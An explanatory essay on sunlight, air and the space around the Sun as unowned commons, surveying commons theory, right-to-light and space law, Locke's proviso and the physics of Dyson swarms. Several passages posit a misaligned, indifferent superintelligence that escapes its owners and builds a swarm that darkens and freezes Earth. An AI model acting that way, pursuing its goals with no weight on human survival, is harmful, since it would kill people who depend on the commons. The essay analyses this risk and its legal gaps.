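# Sunlight, Air and Other Unowned Commons as Channels of Incidental Harm from AI Expansion

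## What are unowned commons, and when is harm through them incidental?

An unowned commons is a resource that many people depend on and to which no person or state holds title. Title is a legally recognised right to a thing, including the right to exclude others from it. A farmer can hold title to a field, but nobody holds title to the atmosphere, the sunlight on its way to the field, or the planet's capacity to radiate heat away, all of which the crop needs.

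For most of history, it mattered little that no one owned sunlight, because nothing people did could noticeably reduce the supply. Air is a more familiar problem, since smoke, acid rain and greenhouse gases harm people who had no part in producing them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now extend the worry to sunlight and heat. An economy run largely by AI systems could grow far larger than the present one, and its demand for energy would grow with it. Such an economy might dim the Sun, warm the planet or alter the air without any intent to harm people and without taking anything they own.

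### What makes a resource a commons

Several disciplines use the word "commons" almost interchangeably with open access, common property, public domain and public goods, according to *What Do We Mean by "the Commons?"* (Vaccaro and Beltran, 2019). *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) is stricter. It defines a common-pool resource as one where keeping people from benefiting is especially costly and one user's exploitation leaves less for others. This definition applies whatever the property rights, so it covers both a village irrigation canal and the atmosphere.

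A fishery has both features because boats are hard to keep out and a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others. Bread has only the second, since the baker can withhold it until someone pays. A broadcast weather forecast has only the first, because anyone with a radio can listen and listening doesn't use the forecast up. Economists call goods like the forecast public goods.

The atmosphere is harder to classify. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, calls it a global public good and treats clean air as something one person can enjoy without reducing another's share. Ostrom and her co-authors count it among common-pool resources. Much of this disagreement goes away when we distinguish between uses of the air. One person's breathing leaves practically as much air for others, but a power station discharges waste into the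 atmosphere, which can absorb only a limited amount. Sunlight is similar. A sunbather takes nothing noticeable from anyone, but light that a solar collector absorbs cannot also reach whatever lies behind the collector.

Whether one user's share of a commons comes out of another's depends on how much everyone is using. Ocean fishing is an example. *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1998) quotes the Dutch scholar Hugo Grotius, who wrote in 1625 that the ocean was big enough for any use all the peoples of the world could make of it, including fishing. That was reasonable, given the boats of 1625. By 1989, catches of cod, flounder and haddock on the Georges Bank off New England had fallen to a quarter of their 1960s level, according to a newspaper report cited in *Reflections on the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990).

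### Open access and common property

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the subject famous in 1968 with his essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) quotes its central passage, which concerns a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one more animal keeps everything it earns, which Hardin puts at nearly +1. All the herders share the damage from the extra grazing, so the herder who added the animal bears only a fraction of −1, perhaps a twentieth if there are twenty herders. The herder therefore gains by adding that animal and then another. Every other herder has the same incentive, and together they ruin the pasture.

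Ostrom sets out the same reasoning as a game between two herders on a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals. If each grazes half that number, each makes a profit of 10. If both graze as many as they like, both make nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other makes 11. Each herder therefore does better by overgrazing whatever the other does, making 11 instead of 10 if the other holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if the other overgrazes. So both overgraze and make nothing, when they could have made 10 each.

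Elinor Ostrom objects to what people infer from the prisoner's dilemma. The game treats the rules as fixed, as they are for prisoners in a cell, but people who share a resource can often change the rules. Her example is the inshore fishery at Alanya, Turkey, where about a hundred fishers were fighting over the best spots in the early 1970s, sometimes violently. Over the next decade or so, members of the local cooperative worked out a system by trial and error. Each September the licensed fishers draw lots for a list of named sites, spaced so that one net does not block the fish from the next. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west, so that all have an equal chance at the migrating stock. The fishers enforce the system themselves, since anyone who takes a good site out of turn will meet the person whose turn it is. The few disputes were settled at the coffeehouse.

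No fisher at Alanya owns a site and no ministry runs the fishery, but its rules make it common property, which means a group holds the rights to the resource and can exclude others. Under open access, there are no enforced rights. Frischmann and colleagues argue that Hardin's story conflated common property with open access, and that it also confused a scarce resource with the way people govern it. Hardin later accepted part of this criticism, writing thirty years after the original essay that, judging by the critics, its most serious mistake was to leave out the word "unmanaged".

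Ostrom and colleagues agree with the other camp that a valuable resource left to open access will degrade. The two camps disagree about how often users find a way to prevent this, and whether doing so requires state control or private ownership. Some evidence comes from a satellite image of the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Mongolia had let herders keep their traditional group property and seasonal movements, and about a tenth of its pasture in the area was degraded. In the Chinese part, where state collectives had been followed by division among households, more than a third was degraded. In the Russian part, under state collectives, about three-quarters was degraded. The three areas may differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it weakens the claim that only a government or a private owner can save a pasture.

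The optimism that Alanya supports does not transfer directly to sunlight. According to Ostrom and her co-authors, users are more likely to organise when they trust one another, share an understanding of how the resource works and depend on it for much of their living. Organising is harder when the resource is large and complex and its users want different things. The atmosphere has all of these problems, and they would be worse for the space around the Sun.

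Another difference is that users in a tragedy of the commons harm themselves as well as each other. Each fisher at Alanya could hurt the others and be hurt by them, and even Hardin's greedy herder eventually loses his pasture. An AI economy that gathered sunlight between the Sun and the Earth could leave the Earth in the dark and still have all the light it could use. Because this harm runs in only one direction, it needs a different concept.

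### Externalities and incidental harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone with no part in the decision that causes it. Econlib's *Arthur Cecil Pigou* credits the idea to the economist Alfred Marshall and its development to Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou describes a person A who, while providing a paid service to a person B, "incidentally" does good or harm to others. A cannot charge those who benefit, and those who are harmed cannot make A compensate them.

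Suppose a factory spends $8 to make something that sells for $10, and its smoke does $5 of damage to the neighbours. The owner would make a $2 profit, so they go ahead, although everyone taken together is worse off by $3. Helbling concludes more generally that producers make too much of anything whose costs fall partly on other people. Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the damage, which only works if a government is strong enough to collect it. A government can usually tax a factory, but it would have much more trouble taxing an AI economy more powerful than any state.

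Suppose a company wants to build a data centre. It could seize a farm and build there, or it could buy the plot next door and put up a building so tall that it shades the farmer's field for most of the day. The crop fails either way, but only the seizure violates the farmer's title, and a court could order the company off the land for it. If the field is shaded, the farmer still owns it and has no claim that a court would hear unless local law grants a separate right to light. People on a darkened Earth would be in much the same position, since they would still own their property but no light would reach it.

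The shadow is also an example of incidental harm, which is a side effect of pursuing an aim and is neither the aim itself nor a means to it. Philosophers have long discussed this distinction as double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers, one who kills civilians to break the enemy's will and one who attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die. A rough test is whether the plan would still work if the victims were unharmed. The attack on morale would fail without civilian deaths, while the attack on the military target would still succeed. The harm to the farmer is incidental by this test, because the tall building would serve the company just as well if the farmer's wheat grew in the shade.

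The distinction is not always this clear. A company that seized the farm might insist that it only wanted the land and that the farmer's ruin was a regrettable side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution of it. One proposal, from the philosopher Warren Quinn, is to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. By that test, the seizure is arguably the worse kind of harm, because the company's plan requires removing the farmer, while putting up the tall building requires nothing from the farmer.

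Whether harm is intended and whether it violates a property right are separate questions. A neighbour who builds a wall out of spite to shade the farmer's field does deliberate harm but may not violate any property right. A driver who loses control and crashes through the fence damages the farmer's property without meaning to. Harm through an unowned commons is most troubling when it is unintended and violates no property right, because the victim has no legal claim to the commons and no enemy whose hostility might have given some warning.

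Harm is not excusable just because it is incidental. The doctrine of double effect has always required a good enough reason for the harm, and plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. The encyclopedia cites the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that agents must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to spare the people they foresee hurting. An agent that could spare a whole planet by giving up little, and did not, would fail that standard badly, but an AI might not hold itself to any such standard.

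### Superintelligence, the Dyson swarm and the channels of harm

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, or than humanity as a whole, at nearly every task. Human industry today is far from able to collect energy on the scale of the Solar System, but a superintelligence, or an economy of them, might be able to.

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers or the public want it to have, but it need not be hostile. The most important case for incidental harm is an indifferent AI, which gives human survival no weight, for or against. It would affect people only through what it did for other reasons.

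The AI might be building a Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, which is a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun that together capture much of its output. Some writers call it a Dyson sphere or shell, which suggests a solid object, but separate collectors would capture the light just as well. Nearly all the Sun's light misses the Earth and goes off into space, so a swarm is an obvious project for an agent that wants energy. Whether the Earth stayed lit would depend on whether the builder left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

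Intercepted sunlight is the most dramatic channel through which AI expansion could harm people, who need steady light to grow food and keep the oceans from freezing. A second channel is waste heat. Almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and the planet must shed heat into space fast enough to stay at a temperature people and their crops can bear. The third is changed air, because people need enough oxygen, few poisons, and greenhouse gases at a level that keeps the climate liveable. Industry on the ground could cause harm through waste heat and changed air even without a swarm.

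### The dispute over sparing the Earth

One argument is that an AI able to do all this would still spare the Earth, because the Solar System is so large that leaving the Earth its light would mean giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, attributes this argument to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known voices warning of extinction from AI, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He argues that leaving a gap in its swarm would give the AI slightly less energy, and that an agent with no reason to accept even a slight loss will not accept it. Someone would have to give the AI a reason to spare the Earth, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody yet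 knows how to do that.

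## Who has a claim to sunlight, air or the space around the Sun?

Nobody owns sunlight, but courts have often had to settle disputes in which one person's building shades another's property. Their rulings assign an entitlement, which is the law's decision about which side of a conflict has the right. The side that gets the entitlement does not have to own the light, and which side gets it varies a good deal from place to place.

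### Sunlight on land

In English law, section 3 of the *Prescription Act 1832* makes the right to light "absolute and indefeasible" once light has reached a building for twenty years without interruption, unless the owner received the light under a written agreement. The Law Commission's *Rights to Light* (2015) classes this as an easement, a right over someone else's land, in this case to receive light through one's windows across a neighbour's plot.

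The right is narrower than the wording suggests. It belongs to buildings, so the farmer with the shaded wheat field could not use it. In 1979, however, the Court of Appeal protected the light that a greenhouse needed for its plants. Since a House of Lords decision of 1904, an owner whose window loses light can complain only if too little is left for ordinary use.

A court may also award damages for blocked light instead of granting an injunction. The High Court of Justice did this in *Cooper v Ludgate House Limited* (2025), after finding that a developer had unlawfully blocked neighbouring owners' light. The judge awarded "negotiating damages", which estimate what the owners could reasonably have charged for giving up the right. Maitland Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Cooper v Ludgate House Limited* (2025), a notice from the claimants' barristers, gives the sums as £500,000 and £350,000,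 believed to be the highest negotiating damages in a right-to-light case.

American courts enforce express agreements about light, but they rejected the English rule that long use can create a right to it, as unsuited to a developing country. The best-known case is the District Court of Appeal of Florida's *Fontainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc.* (1959). The Fontainebleau, a luxury hotel in Miami Beach, was adding a fourteen-storey tower twenty feet from its boundary with the Eden Roc, another luxury hotel. In winter, the tower would shade the Eden Roc's pool and sunbathing areas from about two in the afternoon. The trial judge stopped the work on the principle that no one may use their property to injure another.

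The appeal court reversed the decision. It held that the principle protects only a neighbour's lawful rights, and that a landowner has no legal right to light from across the boundary without a contract or statute. If a building serves a useful purpose, the neighbour has no claim, even if the builder acted partly out of spite. The court suggested that anyone who wanted a different rule should seek a change to the city's zoning ordinance.

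The Supreme Court of Wisconsin took another view in *Prah v. Maretti* (1982). Glenn Prah had solar collectors on the roof of his house. Richard Maretti bought the lot to the south and began building a house that would shade the collectors. Prah asked him to move the house several feet. When they could not agree, Prah sued for private nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with someone's enjoyment of their land that does not involve entering it.

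The court accepted that Wisconsin had long refused such claims, but thought the reasons were out of date. Earlier judges had protected an owner's freedom to build, put rapid development first, and treated sunlight as a comfort that a lamp could replace. By 1982 the state regulated land use much more heavily, and sunlight had become a source of energy. The court therefore held that blocking sunlight can be a nuisance if the conduct is unreasonable. It allowed Prah to pursue his claim but did not decide whether he should win. The legislature later went further with the Wisconsin Statutes' *Obstruction of solar or wind energy system*, which makes a structure or plant a private nuisance if it interferes with a solar system already installed on nearby property.

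*Prah* is encouraging for anyone worried about a Dyson swarm, because it shows that courts can create an entitlement to sunlight when the light becomes valuable enough. A court weighing the survival of agriculture against some extra computing would almost certainly favour agriculture. But these rules apply between neighbours who are both under the power of a local court, and a collector orbiting the Sun doesn't adjoin anyone's land.

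### Air, public trust and harm between states

Roman law had a category for things that no one could own. The *Institutes* of the emperor Justinian, a legal textbook from 533, lists the air, running water, the sea and the seashore as common to all by natural law. Wild animals and fish, by contrast, belonged to nobody only until someone caught them, and then they belonged to the catcher.

Sunlight in space resembles both. Light from the Sun is like the sea, but once a collector has turned it into electricity, it is more like a caught fish, and the collector's operator would no doubt claim it. Treating a resource as common to all therefore protects everyone's freedom to use it but doesn't set how much any one user may take.

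Under the public trust doctrine, a government holds certain resources, traditionally navigable waters and the land beneath them, on behalf of the public and may not simply give them away. Illinois granted a railway company much of the bed of Chicago's harbour in 1869 and repealed the grant in 1873. The US Supreme Court upheld the repeal in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), reasoning that the state could not abandon its control over waters in which the whole public had an interest.

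Campaigners have tried to extend the public trust to the atmosphere, with little success. Oregon's supreme court declined to extend it in *Chernaik v. Brown* (2020). That year a federal appeals court also dismissed *Juliana v. United States*, in which 21 young people accused the federal government of failing to protect the climate. The majority concluded that courts had no power to order the plan the plaintiffs wanted. Even a successful case would bind only the claimants' own government, and the companies doing the damage might belong to another country.

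Harm that crosses borders falls under the no-harm rule of international law. The rule goes back to a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged land in the American state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, later widened this to a duty to respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control.

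The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) applied the rule to climate change. It held that states must try to prevent significant harm to the climate system, even when the harm comes from many small contributions and each state's share is hard to determine. The judges rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct harm from one country to another. States must also regulate private companies, so a government that makes no serious effort to limit their emissions may itself be breaking the law.

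Under the opinion, a state can breach this duty whether or not anyone proves damage, but a state that wants compensation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its own loss. The judges thought this link would be harder to prove for climate change than for local pollution, but not impossible. They described the atmosphere as a global commons that all states have an interest in protecting. Any state may therefore demand that a breach stop, but only an injured state can claim compensation for itself.

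The advisory opinion's reasoning would also fit a solar project that dimmed the Earth, although the General Assembly had asked only about greenhouse gases and an advisory opinion is not binding in the way a judgment is. Causation might be simpler to prove, since astronomers could work out which collectors were casting the shadow, whereas carbon dioxide from different emitters mixes in the atmosphere.

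The difficulty is that the duty requires only due diligence. A state must take every measure reasonably available to it, but it is not at fault merely because those measures fail. A government that let a company build a dangerous swarm would probably be in breach. But if a government did all it could and still lost control of an AI, its neighbours might have no claim under the rule, however much sunlight they lost.

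Sovereignty does not fill this gap. A state can forbid flights through its airspace, but that airspace does not extend over the high seas, and international law does not define how high it reaches. CFG's *International law and SAI deployment*, a think-tank factsheet, makes both points about stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet with reflective particles. It concludes that no existing rule would effectively stop one country from going ahead alone. Sovereignty would offer even less protection against a collector millions of kilometres away than against particles in the stratosphere.

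### The space around the Sun

The main treaty on space is the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), usually called the Outer Space Treaty. Article I makes space free for all states to explore and use, and requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries. Article II bars states from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way.

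A swarm's builder could rely on the freedom in Article I, since gathering sunlight is a use of space. An opponent could object that a swarm which darkens the Earth is not for the benefit of all countries, and that permanently filling the useful orbits with collectors amounts to appropriation by occupation. Both objections are reasonable, but the treaty does not specify how much use is too much. Article II also gives the Earth's inhabitants no share of the light. It prevents states from owning the space around the Sun, so a state worried about a swarm could not buy that space to keep it empty.

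Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. The state must authorise and continually supervise the companies' activities. National law determines how much environmental review this involves, and in the United States the amount required for large satellite constellations is already contested.

The wording of Article IX is too narrow to prohibit dimming. It requires states to avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" that result from bringing in extraterrestrial matter, which covers contamination by material from the Moon, for example, but not a shadow. States must also consult before doing anything that might interfere with other states' activities in space. A government whose solar-powered satellites would lose light could request a consultation on that ground, but one that would lose only crops would have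 to rely on the article's general duty to show "due regard" for the interests of other parties.

The 1977 ENMOD treaty deals more directly with changes to the environment, but it prohibits only hostile uses of environmental modification, according to SRM360, an information service on proposals to reflect sunlight. A swarm built for energy would fall outside the treaty because the harm would be incidental.

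That leaves compensation after harm occurs. Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state that launches an object liable for damage the object does to another state or its people. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention, builds on this rule by making liability absolute for damage on the Earth's surface, so the victim does not have to show that anyone was careless.

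The results of shading the Earth would surely count as damage under the Convention, which defines damage as loss of life, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property. A failed harvest could bring all of these. It is less clear whether a space object that shaded the Earth would have "caused" the damage in the Convention's sense. According to Pedrazzi's encyclopedia article *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (2008), the drafters chiefly had physical impact in mind, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Convention covers harm by other means, such as radio waves. The causal link must in any case be sufficiently direct.

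A shadow is at least as indirect as a radio wave, because the collector touches nothing on Earth and only blocks light. But the text does not mention impact, and its stated purpose is full compensation for victims. Work on solar geoengineering gives some support to a broad reading. In *The direct application and potential indirect contribution of space law*, Neef (2025) argues that space law would apply directly to a large satellite sunshade. A tribunal would probably accept the claim if one enormous shade cut off a country's light and its crops died that season. It would have more trouble with a dimming of half a per cent, because it would have to separate the effect on each harvest from that of the weather.

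Only states can bring claims under the Convention, either on their own behalf or for their people. They claim against the launching state, which is any state that launched the object, paid for the launch, or provided the territory or facility. The Convention excludes claims for the launching state's own citizens. If an American company's swarm dimmed the whole planet, Kenya could claim from the United States on behalf of Kenyan farmers, but a farmer in Kansas would have to rely on American courts. States that launch something together are each liable for all the damage, but the Convention has no equivalent rule for states that separately launch collectors whose combined shade causes the damage.

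If negotiations fail, either side can demand a three-member Claims Commission, but its award is only a recommendation unless both have agreed to be bound. When Pedrazzi was writing, no state had set one up, and only one claim had been made under the Convention. That claim followed the 1978 crash of Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars towards the search and clean-up. The Soviet Union paid roughly half and never explicitly admitted liability.

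The rules fit a swarm even less well if machines build it in space, because the treaties were written for objects launched from Earth by rocket. Collectors made from asteroid metal might never have been "launched" in that sense, and they would come from a place that no state can claim as territory. Pedrazzi reports that most lawyers would attribute a private launch to the company's home state, even if it took place on the high seas. The same reasoning might cover a company's factory on an asteroid, but it would not obviously cover an AI that had escaped its owners and was building for itself.

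### Enough, and as good

The law barely addresses how much of the Sun anyone may take, but moral philosophy has an influential answer. In the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them, at least where "enough, and as good" is left for others. Philosophers call this condition Locke's proviso. Locke gave the example of a man who takes a long drink from a river. Nobody else can complain, because they still have a whole river to drink from.

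Until now, using sunlight has been like drinking from the river, since it has left plenty for everyone else. A swarm that collected only light that would otherwise leave the Solar System would not reduce the sunlight reaching Earth. It might still violate a strict reading of the proviso, because once it had filled the best orbits, latecomers would not find enough and as good for swarms of their own.

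Robert Nozick thought this reading too strict to be workable. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he starts with a person who finds nothing left to take. Whoever took the last piece broke the proviso by leaving that person with nothing to take. The person who took the piece before that also broke it, because they left the last taker unable to take anything without breaking the proviso, and so worse off. The same reasoning applies to every earlier taker, back to the first, so on the strict reading nobody could ever have acquired anything in limited supply.

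Nozick therefore proposed a weaker condition. Others may lose the chance to acquire a thing, but they must not be worse off because they can no longer freely use what they used before. A person whose acquisition would make others worse off may still go ahead if they compensate those others in full. Nozick's example of a violation is a person who takes the only water hole in a desert and charges whatever they like.

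A swarm that dims the Earth fails both versions, since people were already using that light to grow their food. The weaker version would still allow the swarm if the builder made up the loss, perhaps by beaming light back or supplying food and power. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as worse off. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick sets a low bar by comparing people's position only with what it would have been had the thing stayed unowned. A builder could argue that the AI economy had left people richer, even under a slightly dimmer Sun, than they would have been without it. That argument fails once the cold starts to kill people, because the builder cannot compensate those who have died.

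None of these rules gives anyone title to the sunlight that reaches the Earth. States and people do have claims against those who harm them, but every such claim needs a defendant that a court can reach, such as a developer with a bank account or a government that cares about its reputation. An AI that no state controlled would not be such a defendant. Locke wrote that people with no judge on Earth are left with an "appeal to heaven", by which he meant fighting for their rights, but they would probably lose a fight against a superintelligence.

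## How could collecting energy around the Sun change the light and heat that reach Earth?

A Dyson swarm could harm the Earth by blocking its sunlight or by sending it too much heat. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit would block light on its way here. If the collectors were outside it, the Earth would receive some of their heat on top of its normal sunlight.

### Collectors inside the Earth's orbit

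The best-known construction plan comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper about how a civilisation could colonise other galaxies. The plan is to take Mercury apart and place the collectors at about Mercury's present distance from the Sun. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres, some 80 million times the Earth's surface. Half of Mercury's mass could cover this sphere with reflectors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

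If the collectors evenly covered a tenth of a sphere around the Sun, inside Earth's orbit, they would block a tenth of Earth's sunlight, and a complete swarm would block all of it. But the collectors could not keep the energy they absorbed. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, points out that a swarm that stored the Sun's output would soon break apart. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Shared across a swarm with the mass of Mercury, that is more than 1,000 joules per kilogram every second, enough to melt iron in about 15 minutes.

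Because the energy ends up as heat, a swarm that computed with everything it collected would have to radiate as much power as the Sun does, but from a much larger and cooler surface. Wright gives the temperature of that surface as

T = T☉ × √(R☉ / R)

where T☉ is the temperature of the Sun's surface (about 5,770 kelvin, or K), R☉ is the Sun's radius and R is the swarm's distance from the Sun's centre. The formula works because the power a surface radiates depends on its area and on the fourth power of its temperature. A sphere four times as wide has sixteen times the area, so it can shed the same power at half the temperature. Mercury's distance is about 83 solar radii, so a complete swarm there would settle at roughly 630 K, or 360 °C.

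Seen from Earth, this swarm would be a black disc about 45 degrees across, replacing the Sun's half-degree disc. If it radiated evenly in all directions, it would still deliver about 1,360 watts to each square metre facing it at the top of the atmosphere, as the Sun does now. Almost all of that power would arrive as infrared.

Plants could not use the swarm's radiation. According to *Thermodynamic limits on oxygenic photosynthesis around M-dwarf stars* (2023), photosynthesis that releases oxygen needs light with wavelengths between 400 and about 750 nanometres. Photons of longer wavelength carry too little energy to split water. The paper, which is about planets of small, dim stars, suggests that even a star at nearly 3,000 K may give off too little usable light. Only about three ten-billionths of the radiation from a swarm at 630 K would have a wavelength below 750 nanometres, which would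 give the Earth less than a thousandth of the light of a full Moon.

Plants that could use longer wavelengths would not solve the problem. *Photosynthetic exergy I. Thermodynamic limits for habitable-zone planets* (2026) estimates that photosynthesis based on splitting water could use light of at most 1.0 or 1.1 micrometres. Even an organism at that limit could use only about two millionths of the swarm's output.

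### Would the Earth freeze?

None of the usual proposals for harvesting a star's energy would by default leave enough sunlight to keep plants growing and the climate stable, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky refers to sunlight "not transformed to infrared", which implies that infrared would still reach Earth. His wording is more careful than the blunter claim that the whole biosphere would freeze once an AI had enclosed the Sun.

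The claim about plants is right for any complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit. Whether the Earth would freeze depends on what the swarm does with the energy.

The Earth catches sunlight across a disc but sheds heat from its whole surface, which has four times the area. If it absorbed all the sunlight that now reaches it and had no greenhouse effect, a simple energy balance gives a first estimate of 278 K (5 °C) for its average temperature. The real average is about 15 °C because greenhouse gases more than make up for the sunlight that clouds and ice reflect. Under an infrared swarm, both effects would probably shrink. Clouds and ice reflect much less infrared than visible light. The greenhouse effect relies on sunlight passing through the air to warm the ground, but carbon dioxide and water vapour would absorb much of the swarm's infrared high in the atmosphere.

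An average of 5 °C would be colder than the last ice age. Ice would cover much of the land, but the oceans would not freeze solid. A proper climate model might give a figure many degrees higher or lower.

The result changes a great deal if the swarm sends its energy elsewhere. Wright calculates how much power a swarm could in principle export as a radio beam or in some other form that carries almost no entropy. The limit is 1 − (R☉/R)^(2/3), which comes to about 95% at Mercury's distance. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that about a third of the collected energy does useful work, and their swarm could send that third away. The same energy balance gives these results for a complete swarm at Mercury's distance:

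| What the swarm does | Light for plants | Total power reaching Earth | Rough average temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes with everything it collects | None | 100% | 5 °C |
| Exports a third | None | 67% | −22 °C |
| Exports 95% | None | 5% | −140 °C |

A builder might have several reasons to export energy. Armstrong and Sandberg would use it to launch probes to other galaxies, though their most energy-intensive option for 30-gram payloads takes only six hours of the Sun's output, too little to cool the Earth. Wright mentions making antimatter, which would store energy as mass. Another use is star lifting, the removal of matter from the Sun. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes a swarm at ten solar radii that focuses light onto a small patch of the Sun's surface until particles there escape. The energy used to remove this matter would not be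 available to warm the Earth.

Earth's temperature would also depend on the direction in which the collectors radiated their waste heat. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) suggests that a civilisation could hide its swarm by radiating waste heat away from possible observers. Radiators that mostly faced above and below the plane of the planets would chill the Earth by directing heat away from it, even if the builder chose that layout for an unrelated reason.

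In the coldest case, the land would probably freeze within weeks, but the oceans hold so much heat that they would take over a century to freeze completely at the Earth's present rate of heat loss. Ice would insulate the water and slow the freezing further.

People would run out of food long before that. They could grow crops under lamps, but the supplement's figure of 100 watts per person understates the power needed. If crops turn about 1% of the light they receive into food, feeding eight billion people would take 80,000 gigawatts of light, roughly four times the world's present energy use, before any losses in the lamps. The claim that Earth would freeze is therefore too strong for a swarm that only computes, but the darkness alone would be enough to kill most people.

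### Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit

A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would not reduce daylight on Earth. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025), the main study of such a swarm's effects, examines whether a sphere of solar panels could work and how it would affect the Earth. Peters, a solar-cell researcher in Germany, told the trade publication pv magazine that a project on this scale is "at least today, absurd and comical", but that he found it a useful way to think about unintended consequences.

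The method requires every part of the system to give off as much energy as it takes in. Peters treats the panels as a grey body, which absorbs only part of the radiation falling on it, with a black outer layer to shed heat. At one astronomical unit (AU), the mean distance from the Earth to the Sun, the sphere would be at about 400 K and could convert at most 25% of the light into electricity. Larger spheres run cooler, which suits solar panels, but they need more material.

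Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete sphere of solar panels beyond Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140 K. Earth would receive infrared from the whole sky, day and night, in addition to its usual sunlight.

The 140 K warming that Universe Today attributes to large spheres in general probably applies only to those just outside the Earth's orbit. By the energy balance from the previous section, a complete black sphere with a radius of R astronomical units (AU) sends the Earth 4/R² times as much heat as the Sun does. At 1 AU, this would bring the Earth's total heat to five times normal and warm it by about 138 K. The warming would be about 48 K for a sphere at 2.13 AU and only about 3 K at 10 AU.

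Peters also considers a partial sphere at 2.13 AU, with panels covering 22% of its surface. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40% of the mass of Mercury, in a layer about a fifth of a millimetre thick. It would generate 15.6 yottawatts (15.6 × 10²⁴ watts), which is 4% of the Sun's output and several hundred billion times what humanity uses now. It would warm the Earth by less than 3 K.

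The low warming estimate seems to depend on the black outer layer. A rough calculation gives 5 or 6 K of warming if the panels shed heat equally from both faces, so Peters's design must send most of the heat outward. A builder that did not care about the Earth might still choose this design, because the outer layer also keeps the panels cool enough to work well.

Peters concludes that only a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit could produce power efficiently and still let life on Earth continue, and that people would need a way to control the planet's temperature. This is consistent with Universe Today's headline, which describes a complete sphere, since life survives only under a partial or much larger one. A warming of nearly 3 K would still be harmful. Peters notes that it is about as much as greenhouse gases are already on course to cause.

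### Where would a builder put the collectors?

The effect on Earth would depend on which kind of swarm is built, and the builder's choice would depend largely on which resources are in short supply.

Wright shows that a swarm's maximum rate of computing is proportional to √(R/R☉) − 1, where R is the swarm's radius and R☉ is the Sun's. Larger swarms can compute faster because they are cooler, and erasing a bit of information takes less energy at a lower temperature. But the gain is small compared with the extra material needed. Moving a complete swarm from Mercury's distance to 2.13 AU would multiply its computing by about 2.5 and its area by 30. Wright therefore concludes that the best use of a limited mass is usually a small, hot swarm close to the star.

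*Slysh haloes* (2026) considers a builder that is short of energy instead. To maximize its total computation over the life of the universe, the builder should spread its machines out and run them very cold. A swarm 100 AU from the Sun would not reduce the sunlight reaching Earth and would warm the planet by a few hundredths of a degree at most.

An AI economy in its first decades of expansion would presumably be short of collectors rather than sunlight, since it would still be catching only a tiny part of the Sun's output. This makes the small, hot swarm, the kind that blocks light, more likely at first. Relying on solar panels would make that swarm less likely, since Universe Today reports that spheres inside the Earth's orbit either get too hot for panels to work well or take too much of the Earth's sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan allows for heat engines instead, which would cope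 better with the heat.

The effect on Earth also depends on which orbits the collectors occupy. Mercury's orbit is tilted by 7 degrees to the Earth's, so a thin ring of collectors in Mercury's orbital plane would pass in front of the Sun, as seen from Earth, for only about a week, twice a year. The rest of the time it would pass above or below the Sun. The Earth would lose sunlight all year only if the builder filled orbits at many different angles, and the builder could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight if it had a reason to.

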